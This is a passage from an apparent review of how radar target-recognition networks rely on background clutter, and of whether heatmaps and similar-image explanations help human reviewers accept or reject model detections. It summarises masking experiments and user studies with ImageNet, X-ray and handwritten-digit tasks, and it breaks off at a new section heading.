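The results varied by little more than a percentage point between seeds. This variation measures how stable the training is, and results could still differ on other collections of images.

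The 63.3% is also hard to interpret, because the official split for familiar scenes divides the chips at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing. Shaya avoids making random splits because they put near-duplicate neighbouring views of one vehicle on both sides, but this official split has the same problem. The network may therefore have recognised particular patches of ground it had seen in training, rather than a general kind of ground associated with a class. Either cue is spurious, but a memorised patch of ground would be no use anywhere else.

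Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a radar foundation model, meaning a large network that learns from a broad collection of radar images before a developer adapts it to a task. SARATR-X had learned to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. With whole chips, it scored within half a point of ConvNeXt. With only the background visible, it scored higher than ConvNeXt, at 79.2% against 73.3% on MSTAR and 67.5% against 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR. Shaya suggests, but did not test, that filling in radar images teaches a network to model terrain well. The comparison covers one foundation model and one training recipe.

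Shaya takes this as a sign that SARATR-X relies more on the background. But training a network on background alone measures how much class information it can extract from the background when it has no other input. A network trained on whole chips might use less of that information, or none. To show that networks do use it, researchers have to test networks trained on whole chips, for example with Belloni and colleagues' masks or a change of scene.

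### Why a network can ignore a sufficient cue

Shaya's network reached 98.5% on MSTAR with only the vehicle visible, but Belloni and colleagues' network fell from 98% to 33% when they hid the clutter, mainly because the two networks were trained differently. Shaya's network was trained without any clutter outside the square, so it had to learn to tell the vehicles apart. Belloni and colleagues' network had both the vehicle and the clutter in every training chip, so it didn't have to learn to classify from only one of them.

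Suppose a network gives a class one point if the vehicle matches and one point if the clutter matches, and reports the class when the total exceeds 1.5. On familiar ground both always match, so the total is 2 and the network makes no mistakes. If someone blacks out the clutter, the total drops to 1 and the network no longer reports the class. A threshold of 0.5 would have let it recognise the class from the vehicle alone, but nothing in the training data favours the lower threshold. Hiding the vehicle instead causes the same failure, much as in the 2S1's row of the earlier table.

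So the vehicle was sufficient for recognition, but the network did not have to rely on it. The size of the gap between 98.5% and 33% is less informative, because the two studies used different networks. Belloni and colleagues' network had also not been trained on chips with black surroundings, so the black area itself may have caused some of its failures. Shaya's "vehicle only" chips also contain a good deal of ground, since the median vehicle box on ATRNet-STAR measures 45 by 45 pixels and fills less than a third of the 80-pixel square. Heiligers and Huizing used masks that followed the vehicle's outline, so their 97.2% is clearer evidence that the vehicle is sufficient on MSTAR.

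### A change of scene

A network that uses the background gets the right answers as long as the background stays the same, so a reviewer has nothing to correct. The errors appear when the model is used in new terrain. ATRNet-STAR includes an official test for this, in which the network trains on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and then identifies vehicles in a factory area, an urban area and woodland.

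Shaya's whole-chip network scored 96.8% on held-out chips from the training scenes and 22.8% in the new scenes. The background-only network dropped from 75.6% to 6.9%, barely above the 5.2% obtained from the square's position alone. The network trained on vehicles alone did best in all three new scenes, with 30.8% overall. SARATR-X also did better on vehicles alone (26.1%) than on whole chips (16.8%). Including the background therefore lowered accuracy in the new scenes, as the ATRNet-STAR paper had suggested it might.

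However, the background was not the main source of error, since removing it only cut the share of wrong answers from 77% to 69%, leaving roughly nine in ten errors. Some of those may still come from the ground inside the 80-pixel square. Others presumably come from the vehicle's own echo, which can mix with echoes from nearby walls and trees, and even a faithful heatmap would not expose these mistakes.

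Errors due to viewing angle raise the same problem. Shaya tested networks on familiar scenes at new depression angles. The networks averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away and 26% when it was 45° away, compared with 71% to 89% at the angles they had trained on. Shaya suspects that shadow length, layover and the brightest reflecting points change with the angle. These are features of the vehicle and its shadow, so a reviewer could not spot the problem from the background. Vehicles missing from the training library also cause confident errors of this sort.

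Neither dataset closely matches the reviewer's task. Every original chip contains a real vehicle, so the tests cover wrong labels but not detections on empty ground. ATRNet-STAR also labels vehicles by exact model, with 40 models in all, including 13 cars. Mistaking one saloon for another counts as an error in the test but would hardly matter to someone looking for missile launchers.

### What heatmaps show on such models

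If networks use the clutter in MSTAR, heatmaps should show it, but studies that checked have reached opposite conclusions. Heiligers and Huizing found reliance on clutter for six classes. *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP for Deep Learning SAR* (2022) also applies Grad-CAM to a network trained on MSTAR, and concludes that the network uses only the target and not the clutter. Li and colleagues' shares show that networks differ in how much they use clutter, but clutter's share was not close to zero for any of their eight networks.

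Grad-CAM's coarseness could account for some of the disagreement. A network such as ResNet-18 gives a four-by-four map for a 128-pixel chip, so a centred vehicle lies across the four middle cells, which together cover 64 by 64 pixels. Heat in those cells could come from the vehicle or from the grass beside it. Two researchers could therefore look at the same map and disagree about whether the network responds to the target or to its surroundings.

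Fein-Ashley, Kannan and Prasanna (2024), in *Studying the Effects of Self-Attention on SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, found that the heatmaps of a plain ResNet-18 often fell outside the vehicle or on only part of it, although the network was 97.3% accurate. They then added attention modules, extra layers that learn to give more weight to some features or positions. The heatmaps moved onto the whole vehicle, with some heat left on the surroundings. Accuracy rose by at most 0.4 percentage points.

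A reviewer would probably find the second set of maps much more reassuring, but Fein-Ashley and colleagues show maps for only four sample chips, and they did not hide the background or test the networks on new ground. When they added random noise to the images, the best modified network still led by 1.3 points. This is a modest gain in tolerance to noise, and it does not show whether the network had stopped using the clutter or only produced neater maps.

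Stramandinoli and colleagues built a prototype for satellite camera images at Raytheon, using RarePlanes, a public dataset of 253 satellite scenes with about 14,700 hand-labelled aircraft. They wanted to explain closed models, whose internals a customer cannot see, so they trained a second, open network to stand in for the closed one. The stand-in counted an aircraft's engines, from none to four, and they used Grad-CAM to produce heatmaps for it.

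Some of the maps made sense, with heat on the wings, engines and tail. In others, the heat covered too many features or seemingly irrelevant ones, lay at the edge of the image with almost no overlap with the aircraft, or sat on a single wing. Some maps had hardly any pattern. The researchers also looked at many maps together from a similar network for counting tail fins and found so few hot spots that they concluded it was not working properly, which is useful for a developer to know.

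The prototype is less helpful for a single detection. Stramandinoli and colleagues chose the examples by hand and do not report how often each kind of map occurred, or whether the odd maps went with wrong answers. Heat on one wing might be reasonable, since aircraft are symmetrical and a network could learn to count the engines on one side and double them. A more basic problem is that they trained the stand-in model on the dataset's labels, so it could reach the same answer as the closed model using different features of the image. Its heatmap could then highlight the engines while the closed model was responding to the runway.

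In *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories compared heatmap methods more systematically. They trained six networks on simulated radar images of ten military vehicles from the SAMPLE dataset and tested them on real images, where accuracy ranged from 87% to 94%. They applied nine heatmap methods to each network, producing 54 maps for every image chip. The maps were often broadly similar, with most of the heat near the vehicle, and for one lorry all nine methods marked the same bright spot at its tip.

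The agreement did not hold when the researchers evaluated the maps. One measure was faithfulness, which they tested by disturbing random sets of pixels and checking whether the network's score changed most where the map was hottest. Only two of the six networks had faithful maps with a method called Deconvolution, while all six did with Feature Ablation, which replaces small blocks of pixels one after another. The smaller networks also tended to have noisier maps. Bauer and colleagues found no method that was clearly best and recommend using several. That may suit a developer with time to study a model, but a reviewer with nine partly conflicting maps could easily settle on the one that supports a first impression.

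They also measured whether the heatmaps highlighted the vehicle or its shadow. The largest network's heatmaps clearly highlighted the vehicle, while a much smaller network's did so less clearly. Several of the methods compare the image with an all-black one, so a shadow that is already black gets no credit even if the network uses it. The researchers did not score the background separately, so their measurements leave out the comparison that matters most for detecting spurious cues. They also caution that a map can be valid without matching what an expert expects to see.

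### What masking and heatmaps would give a reviewer

A masking test measures how much a network's accuracy depends on a region over a whole test set, while a heatmap gives a hint about one chip. Masking tests are a tool for auditing models, but they can also help the reviewer indirectly, especially if the developer breaks the results down by class, as Belloni and colleagues did. A reviewer who knew that the network identified 70% of BTR70s from the ground alone would have good reason to check every "BTR70" carefully in a new area, and less reason to worry about the background when the network reported a ZSU.

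Such a warning applies equally to every BTR70 report, right or wrong, so it makes the reviewer more suspicious of the whole class without helping to pick out the mistakes within it. In signal detection terms, it would shift the reviewer's criterion for that class but leave d′ within it unchanged, unless it prompted the reviewer to look harder at the vehicle.

Belloni and colleagues also rotated and shifted the MSTAR chips so that all the vehicles lay in the same position, then moved a small black square over them and counted how many chips of each class the network still identified correctly at each position of the square. For most of the tanks, accuracy dropped furthest when the square hid the turret. For the BTR70 and another armoured vehicle, the BRDM, the background mattered more than the vehicle. A network trained without randomly shifted copies of the chips depended on the background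 for more of the classes, although its overall accuracy was only about three points lower. Such a map averages out the peculiarities of individual chips, so it is firmer evidence than any one heatmap, but it again describes a class rather than a single chip.

Only a heatmap made for the chip under review could separate right from wrong detections within a class. But Stramandinoli and colleagues, Bauer and colleagues, and Fein-Ashley and colleagues describe where the heat falls without comparing correct and wrong outputs, so their results cannot show how much to trust such a heatmap. Bauer and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that heatmaps for images a network gets wrong can look much like those for images it gets right. A developer could easily measure how well heatmaps separate the two by running the model on labelled chips from a scene that was not in its training data and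 recording, for each chip, whether the heat overlapped the vehicle and whether the model's label was right.

Masking would also work on a single chip. Cui, Yang and colleagues point out in *Explainability of Deep Networks for SAR Target Recognition via Class Activation Mapping* that a heatmap is static and does not show how the important regions would shift if the input changed. The software could cover the detected object with simulated clutter and run the network again. If the network still gave the label BTR70 with the vehicle covered, the reviewer would have a clear reason to doubt that the label came from the vehicle. If the label changed, the reviewer would know only that the object had affected it, which would also be true if the network had mislabelled a lorry as a launcher.

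## Experiments on judging single images with heatmaps

To test whether heatmaps help people judge a model's output, researchers give some participants the output alone and others the output with a heatmap, then compare their decisions. In February 2024 Müller searched for such experiments on images and found 68 user studies in 52 publications. She included only studies that measured what people did with the heatmaps, because people often like explanations that don't improve their performance.

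### What 68 user studies found

Forty-seven of the 68 studies included a condition without explanations for comparison. Of these, 26 (55.3%) reported a benefit from heatmaps, 14 (29.8%) reported a harm and 33 (70.2%) reported no effect. The percentages add up to 155% because one study can have several results. For example, a study would count towards all three figures if heatmaps made people more accurate on one type of image, less accurate on another, and left their speed unchanged.

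The figures also don't measure the size of the effects. A small gain in one condition counts as much as a large gain in all of them, so Müller warns against overinterpreting the shares. She set no minimum standard for quality, and only 52.9% of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis. So the 55.3% does not mean that a new heatmap display has a better-than-even chance of helping. Only 13.2% of the studies measured how often people agreed with the model, although a heatmap could raise agreement without improving accuracy.

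The task mattered more than the heatmap method. Müller separates tasks about the model, such as predicting its output, from tasks about the image, such as naming the object. Heatmaps helped most in tasks about the model, especially when people had to discover a bias. When people had to classify an image, which includes deciding whether a label fits a photograph, she found no convincing evidence that heatmaps help. Two studies reported benefits for everyday objects, but one compared heatmap users with random guessing, and the other compared regions selected by heatmaps with regions selected at random. Category learning was the only task about the image with consistent benefits. People who received heatmaps as feedback during training classified images more accurately in a later test.

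Müller also found that heatmaps helped in image-focused tasks only when the model was right, which is a problem for a reviewer whose job is to catch the model's mistakes. However, the evidence for this finding is limited. The main evidence from people making decisions is a medical study by Sayres and colleagues (2019), in which heatmaps helped doctors recognise a disease in patients who had it but also led them to diagnose it in patients who did not. The other four studies she cites on this point tested whether novices could learn from heatmaps to tell similar classes apart. Still, the finding agrees with older research on visual inspection, where highlighting helps people when the system is right and misleads them when it is wrong.

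### Accepting or rejecting labels on photographs

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen ran the experiment most like a reviewer's accept-or-reject decision. They recruited 320 people online, mostly without relevant expertise, and showed them photographs with a label and confidence score from ResNet-34, a standard recognition network. Participants said whether each label was right. About half judged photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes of mostly familiar things, and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. The network labels 73.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

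The researchers divided the participants for each collection into five groups of 30 to 35. The first group saw only the label and the confidence score. The second also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, and the third saw a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that gives the class the highest score when the rest are hidden. The fourth group's heatmaps came from a separate program that marks the most prominent object in a picture, regardless of what ResNet-34 does. This control group tested whether a heatmap has to explain the model to be useful. The fifth group saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class. Before each question, every participant also saw a short definition of the class and three random training images of it, so even the first group had examples to compare.

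For each collection, the researchers chose 150 photographs that the network labelled correctly, 150 that it labelled wrongly and 150 adversarial images, which they had altered almost imperceptibly to make the network mislabel them. Two thirds of the labels were therefore wrong, far more than in normal use, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%.

The tables combine accuracy over all images with acceptance rates from the appendix to *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. The adversarial column is estimated from the difference between accuracy on all images and accuracy on natural images. Sensitivity (d′) is calculated from the two acceptance rates for natural images.

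**ImageNet**

| Display | Accuracy, all images | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Adversarial labels accepted (estimate) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 85.6% | 39.2% | 29% | 1.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 89.1% | 40.6% | 30% | 1.47 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 86.7% | 39.7% | 25% | 1.37 |
| Prominent object | 72.1% | 83.8% | 39.6% | 28% | 1.25 |
| Three nearest images | 76.1% | 89.3% | 36.7% | 25% | 1.58 |

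**Dog breeds**

| Display | Accuracy, all images | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Adversarial labels accepted (estimate) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 61.7% | 75.1% | 58.3% | 32% | 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM | 60.6% | 77.9% | 60.5% | 35% | 0.50 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 56.7% | 79.0% | 67.5% | 41% | 0.35 |
| Prominent object | 61.7% | 71.2% | 53.8% | 33% | 0.46 |
| Three nearest images | 57.2% | 79.6% | 67.0% | 42% | 0.39 |

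On ImageNet, Grad-CAM hardly changed accuracy. People who used it accepted slightly more of both the correct and the incorrect labels, but each rate comes from about 300 decisions, so differences of five to eight points could easily be due to chance. Nguyen and colleagues found no significant differences among the three kinds of heatmap. People did significantly better with the nearest images than with Grad-CAM or the prominent-object heatmaps.

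Dog breeds were much harder, and every group scored lower than someone who rejected every label would have. People shown Extremal Perturbation heatmaps accepted four percentage points more of the right labels than people shown confidence alone, but also nine points more of the wrong ones. This group and the nearest-images group were significantly less accurate than the confidence-only group, but the Grad-CAM group was not. Compared with the confidence-only group, the Grad-CAM group accepted two or three points more of both the right and the wrong labels, and its d′ was almost the same, which is what a slightly looser threshold for accepting labels would produce.

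Confident mistakes were especially hard to catch. When the network mislabelled a dog's breed with at least 80% confidence, people accepted the label 74% of the time without a heatmap, 80% with Grad-CAM and 85% with Extremal Perturbation, according to the appendix. Each rate comes from only about 100 decisions, so the differences between displays are uncertain. But people accepted most of the wrong labels with every display, and none of the explanations gave them a dependable way to recognise these errors.

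### A gain that comes from accepting right labels

The deliberately difficult mix of images could hide a benefit in normal use, so Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results for natural images to match how often the network is right and wrong at each level of confidence. They compared the participants with a simple program that accepts every label above a fixed confidence score.

On ImageNet the program was right 80.8% of the time. People with confidence scores were right 84.8% of the time, and people with Grad-CAM 88.8%. This four-point gain from Grad-CAM over confidence scores is the study's best evidence in favour of heatmaps. It comes almost entirely from correct, high-confidence labels, of which people accepted 98.0% with Grad-CAM and 92.2% without. That is about six fewer mistaken rejections in roughly 100 decisions, and the weighting magnifies the difference because such labels make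 up 68% of normal output. Grad-CAM users did not reject more of the wrong labels. If the gain is real, Grad-CAM would help a reviewer keep more true targets but not catch more false ones.

The abstract says that heatmaps "hurt" performance on dog breeds compared with the network alone. In the reweighted results, the network alone got 81.1% and people who saw only its confidence scores got 76.5%. In the appendix breakdown, people who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps got about 80%, slightly less than the network but more than people without heatmaps. Most of the harm in this comparison therefore came from letting people who didn't know dog breeds overrule the network.

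Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning on ImageNet. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, and the six who used nearest images averaged 76.7%. The groups were very small, and no experts worked without an explanation, so the comparison cannot show whether Grad-CAM helped or hurt them. The result does suggest that knowing how Grad-CAM works is not enough to make it useful. These participants were experts in neural networks, and reading the images is a different skill.

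### HIVE

A participant who recognises the object can judge a label without using the explanation. Kim and colleagues (2022) designed an evaluation called HIVE to prevent this. According to Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, participants see the image and a set of explanations but not the class names. They have to choose the correct prediction and work out which one the model made. Müller writes that participants in the heatmap version saw four candidate classes with generic names, each with its own heatmap.

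Overall, people who used heatmaps to choose among four candidates did better than the 25% expected from guessing, though in some conditions they did no better than chance. Müller considers this a weak test because only the heatmaps distinguished the candidates. Doing better than chance shows that the heatmaps contained some information, but a reviewer needs to know whether they add anything to the label and the image.

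HIVE also asked people whether they agreed with a single prediction, which is closer to the reviewer's task. In this task, heatmaps led people to accept wrong predictions. Müller suggests that the heatmaps for right and wrong predictions looked almost identical. If so, a good-looking heatmap would have a likelihood ratio near 1, and it would be rational to ignore it. The participants apparently gave it some weight anyway, and heatmaps increased their reported trust without improving their decisions.

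### Clinicians reading chest X-rays

Chest X-rays resemble overhead imagery in that they are greyscale, they take training to read, and the evidence for a finding can be subtle. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. The model was a DenseNet, another convolutional network, and its Grad-CAM heatmaps had the same coarse seven-by-seven grid as ResNet-50's.

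For each X-ray, the model suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant answered that it was not present, maybe present or definitely present. The suggestion was right in 70% of cases. Every participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: no explanation, a heatmap, a written explanation, or both. Three experienced radiologists had rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much correct medical information each explanation contained. These ratings measure how well the explanations agree with medical evidence, not how faithfully they reflect the model.

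Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. The clearest sign of over-acceptance was that, when the suggestion was wrong, clinicians were 6.2 points less accurate with a written explanation than with a heatmap. On average, they ranked the heatmap model last of the four and believed it was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although the researchers had made all four equally accurate. Heatmaps increased the average decision time from 36.0 to 39.6 seconds.

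The effect of an explanation depended on whether its quality matched the correctness of the suggestion, a difference that matters to a reviewer but is lost in the average. Kayser and colleagues split the cases by whether the radiologists' rating of the explanation was in the upper or lower half. Compared with no explanation, heatmaps reduced accuracy by 4.9 points when a wrong suggestion came with a medically sensible heatmap or a right suggestion came with a poor one. When quality and correctness matched, heatmaps alone seem to have added about two points, and heatmaps with text added 6.3.

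A medically sensible heatmap therefore made clinicians more likely to accept the suggestion, and a poor one made them less likely to. This helps if poor heatmaps mostly accompany wrong outputs, as they did to some degree for this model. But the researchers picked cases to cover the whole range of explanation ratings, so the proportion of misleading heatmaps could be different in normal use. In ATR, look-alikes would increase it.

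### Explaining an object detector

The recognition models in these experiments labelled whole images, whereas ATR software also has to find the object. In *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied YOLO-v5s, a network that both finds and labels objects, on difficult road scenes. It detected some vehicles, missed others and raised false alarms. The heatmaps came from FullGrad-CAM++, a method related to Grad-CAM and designed for detectors.

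The researchers asked 68 young adults at a university to predict what the detector would do. In one task, participants clicked on the vehicles they thought it would find and the objects they thought it would mistake for vehicles. In another, they saw a detected vehicle partly covered by noise and judged whether the detector's output would change. Between two rounds of these tasks, they studied images with boxes in different colours for hits, misses and false alarms. Half the participants could also switch to a heatmap during this training.

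After training, participants predicted more of the false alarms and were better at judging the effect of covering part of a vehicle. They didn't get better at predicting which vehicles the detector would find. The group that saw heatmaps improved no more on any of these measures than the group that saw only the detector's successes and mistakes.

The heatmaps may have added little because participants were already looking at the features the detector used. Qi and colleagues tracked participants' eyes, turned their gaze into maps, and tested these maps as if they were explanations of the detector. They deleted the most-viewed areas first and recorded how the detector's confidence changed. By this test, the gaze maps were about as faithful to the detector as the heatmaps were.

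The setting resembles ATR because the scenes contained several objects and the detector made false alarms. The task was less similar, since participants never had to accept or reject a detection and saw heatmaps only during training, not while making the predictions that were scored. The training also told them which detections were false, which a reviewer at work would not know. Finding no significant difference between two groups of about 34 people doesn't rule out a small benefit.

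The explanation from eye movements may also not hold for radar chips. If a network relies on the brightness of the grass around a tank, reviewers probably aren't looking at that feature, and a heatmap could show them that the grass matters, though not which property of the grass the network uses.

### Where heatmaps helped

The best evidence of a benefit in a practical image task comes from image search. In *Explainable, Interactive Content-Based Image Retrieval*, Vasu, Hu and colleagues asked 476 online workers to find pictures containing a given type of object, such as a fork, among about 123,000 photographs. A convolutional network represented each photograph as a feature vector, and the software returned the photographs whose vectors were closest to that of a sample image. The workers marked results as relevant or irrelevant, and the software used these marks to train a small classifier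 that reordered the rest.

Each worker did one search with heatmaps and one without, for different types of object. The heatmap showed which parts of a result made it similar to the sample. The software produced it by occlusion, measuring how much farther from the sample the picture became with each area covered:

importance of the covered area = max(D′ − D, 0)

D is the distance between the two pictures' feature vectors, and D′ is the distance after covering the area. If a picture of a kitchen was similar to the sample because of its oven, the worker could see this and avoid marking the picture as a good example of a fork.

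For objects that usually appear in cluttered scenes, workers found an average of 18.9 pictures when they had heatmaps and 17.7 when they didn't, a gain of about 6.5%. The p-value was 0.09, which is below the researchers' threshold of 0.1 but above the usual 0.05. The researchers had chosen the object types after a pilot study suggested where heatmaps would help, so the gain may be smaller for other objects. Nearly all of the gain came from small objects in clutter, such as forks and wine glasses, where workers found about 9% more with heatmaps. For large objects in clutter, such as ovens and sinks, the gain was about 1%.

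In the cluttered group, workers with heatmaps found more pictures in total but searched less efficiently. Their searches lasted 589 seconds on average, compared with 441 without heatmaps, and they found 1.9 pictures per minute instead of 2.4. The experiment didn't limit their time, so some of the gain could have come from working longer. Vasu and colleagues counted the pictures people found but did not report how many wrong ones they accepted.

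Small objects in busy scenes are common in overhead imagery, so the result is encouraging for analysts who search an archive for more examples of a vehicle. It applies less well to reviewing detections. The heatmap could help the workers partly because they were teaching the software what to look for. Someone reviewing a single chip normally can't influence the model, and the detection already shows where the object is.

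Some experts have improved with heatmaps too. In Famiglini and colleagues' (2024) study of bone fractures, which Müller reviews, more experienced radiologists were more accurate with detailed heatmaps than with coarse ones. Less experienced radiologists did better with an ordinary colour scale than with one that used red and blue to show whether a fracture was present. These comparisons were between heatmaps, so they show how to design a better one but not whether it is better than none. Strong chess players chose better moves with one type of heatmap and worse moves with two others, because those marked too many or too few squares.

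Kayser and colleagues also cite conflicting medical results. Gaube and colleagues (2023) found that visual explanations improved diagnosis by doctors who were not specialists in the task, whereas Tang and colleagues (2023) found no improvement from maps showing where lung nodules were. Müller found that heatmaps usually did not help experts classify medical images. In the favourable cases, knowing where to look was often hard, and looking there made the answer easier to recognise. A reviewer with a chip centred on one vehicle already knows where to look and needs to identify the vehicle.

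The long record of successful highlighting in visual inspection need not contradict this distinction, because many target-detection studies compare people who have both the model's output and a heatmap with people who have neither. Müller left such studies out because they cannot separate the value of the heatmap from that of the output.

### Does a well-placed heatmap win acceptance?

Researchers often attribute over-acceptance to people treating a heatmap on the object as a sign that the label is right. Müller lists this among the known biases, citing Ray and colleagues (2021), who found that people tended to infer that a model was correct when the heatmap marked informative areas. For example, a viewer who sees a heatmap over a dog's face may forget that a model can base its prediction on the face and still get the breed wrong.

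Zhao and colleagues studied the first half of this process, in which people decide whether a heatmap fits an object. Participants were more willing to call a Grad-CAM heatmap well aligned if it spilled over the edges of the object than if it covered too little of it. They also preferred heatmaps with a sharp division between high and low values. They didn't have to decide whether to accept a label, but the results suggest that imprecision could make a coarse heatmap seem better aligned, since a blob that covers a small vehicle and the ground around it would probably count as a good fit.

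Several results support the second half, that a good fit leads to acceptance. Maehigashi and colleagues (2023), in another study that Müller reviews, found that well-positioned heatmaps led people to agree with predictions whether these were right or wrong. The X-ray results show the same pattern. When radiologists rated a heatmap higher, clinicians were more accurate if the suggestion was right and less accurate if it was wrong, as would happen if they accepted more suggestions in both cases. In the appendix to the dog-breed experiment, the researchers also report that Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation often marked the whole face of a wrongly labelled dog. They think this made the heatmaps persuasive, but they based this interpretation on examples and did not test it separately.

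Other results from the same experiment are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the theory. Nguyen and colleagues measured how well each heatmap overlapped a hand-drawn box around the object, using photographs that the network had labelled correctly. Accuracy on these photographs is the rate at which people accept the label, so a strong effect of position should produce a strong correlation between overlap and accuracy. The correlation was only 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and close to zero for Grad-CAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on either collection. People already accepted most of these labels, which leaves less room for a correlation, but the effect of position can hardly have been large.

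The prominent-object heatmaps are a second problem for the theory. They were designed to always mark the object, so they should have persuaded people at least as well as the other heatmaps. But people who saw them accepted 62.7% of the labels on natural dog photographs, compared with 66.7% for confidence alone and 73.3% for Extremal Perturbation. The researchers suspect that a heatmap over the dog's whole body, or sometimes over something irrelevant, looked too vague to justify a specific breed. If so, heatmaps persuade people by marking the part they consider distinctive, and overlap with the object is a poor measure of how convincing a heatmap will be.

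The effect also depended on whether people could check the label themselves. On ImageNet, where they could usually recognise the object, neither Grad-CAM nor Extremal Perturbation raised acceptance of wrong labels on natural images by more than 1.5 points. On dog breeds, Grad-CAM raised it by two points and Extremal Perturbation by nine. Showing the nearest images, with no heatmap, also raised it by nine points. So part of the over-acceptance may come from showing people anything that looks like supporting evidence when they don't know enough to question it.

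An untrained person looking at a radar chip is much like a participant who doesn't know dog breeds. A trained reviewer can check more of the vehicle's features and may be more like the clinicians. Overall, the clinicians didn't accept more wrong suggestions with heatmaps, but they did worse when a wrong suggestion came with a sensible heatmap. The type of error matters for both trained and untrained viewers. Shen and Huang (2020) asked participants to guess which wrong label a network had given an image. Müller reports that heatmaps made participants worse at this when the network had confused similar-looking classes, and also when the background had caused the mistake, which is where a heatmap ought to be most informative.

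## Experiments on judging single images with similar examples

A similar labelled image lets the viewer compare two objects directly, which a heatmap can't do. In the experiment with ImageNet photographs and dog breeds, showing images from the predicted class improved people's accuracy on familiar objects but raised their acceptance of wrong breed labels by nine percentage points. Other experiments varied how well people knew the subject, which classes the examples came from, and whether the display marked matching parts. None of these experiments used radar or satellite images.

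### Handwritten digits, familiar and unfamiliar

In *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate how correct a neural network's labels for handwritten digits were, and also showed some of them the nearest training images. According to the summary in Ford and Keane's *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (2022), people who saw these images rated wrong labels as "less incorrect" than the others did, though they still recognised the labels as wrong. Ratings of right labels did not change. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), which covers two experiments with 349 people and the same kind of explanation, describes the same effect on wrong labels.

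If ratings rise only for wrong labels, they move closer to the ratings for right labels, so the examples may have made people worse at telling the two apart. But ratings of correctly labelled digits were probably near the top of the scale already, which would hide a general rise in ratings. Someone may also rate a wrong label higher without accepting it, for example because they find it understandable that the network read a looped 2 as an 8.

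Nearly everyone can read these digits, so Ford and Keane repeated the task with numerals that their participants could not read. They recruited 96 native English speakers online and showed them ordinary digits and numerals from Kannada, an Indian script. For each script, a participant judged 12 right labels and 9 wrong ones, each shown with the three nearest training images. Participants had also seen a labelled reference image of every numeral. They rated each label's correctness from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 4 or 5 as accepting the label and 1 or 2 as rejecting it.

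| | Familiar digits | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 77% | 43% |
| Average correctness rating of wrong labels | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Average helpfulness rating of the examples for wrong labels | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Average time on wrong labels | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

The counts for right labels seem to leave out undecided ratings of 3. If the counts for wrong labels do too, participants accepted 23% of the wrong labels on familiar digits and 57% on Kannada numerals, and their sensitivity (d′) fell from about 3.4 to 1.1. They spent no longer on the wrong Kannada labels and found the examples at least as helpful, even though they missed more errors.

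Ford and Keane conclude that the examples did not improve people's ability to spot errors in the unfamiliar script, but their experiment can't establish this because every participant saw examples. People without them might have done worse. The experiment does show that three similar images and a reference chart are not enough to make up for a lack of expertise. A novice doesn't know how much a numeral can vary before it becomes a different one, and someone new to radar images has the same problem with the bright points of a vehicle.

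### Predicting a classifier's mistakes

The digit studies do not show whether neighbours help people anticipate a model's errors. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Won't you see my neighbor?* with 149 online workers and a program that classified photographs as baseball or not baseball. Most of the non-baseball photographs showed other sports. For each photograph, in three blocks of 20, participants gave their own answer, predicted the program's answer, and then learned what the program had answered. In each block, the program classified 14 photographs correctly, mislabelled three as baseball and missed three that did show baseball.

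In the second and third blocks, about half of the participants also saw the photograph's four nearest neighbours. These could come from either class, and the researchers chose photographs whose neighbours often belonged to the other class.

| Average correct predictions, of 20 | Without neighbours | With neighbours in blocks 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Block 2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
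| Block 3 | 12.8 | 14.3 |

The differences in the second and third blocks were statistically significant. But someone who always predicted that the program would be right would have scored 14, so people with neighbours barely beat this rule, and people without them never reached it. The scores also combine predictions of the program's successes and mistakes. An average of 14.3 could mean that people predicted 13 of the 14 successes and 1.3 of the six mistakes, or 11 successes and 3.3 mistakes. The neighbours improved prediction overall, but it is unclear how much they helped people foresee mistakes.

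Participants also did better with neighbours when most of the neighbours belonged to the class that the program chose, and worse when few did. Glasgow and colleagues found the neighbours by compressing 4,096 features to a flat map, while the program used all of the features. Some neighbours on the map may therefore have had little to do with the program's decision.

A less expected result was that similar images from the wrong class made people worse at classifying the photographs, even though the photographs were easy. People without neighbours classified 98.1% correctly. People with neighbours started at 98.9% but dropped to 92.4% and 93.4% once the neighbours appeared, more than tripling the error rate. For one photograph, only 56% of them gave the right answer, compared with 99% of the people who saw it alone. This result matters more to a reviewer than how well people predict the model's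 output, because a reviewer already knows the output but has to judge what the object is.

### Marking the parts that match

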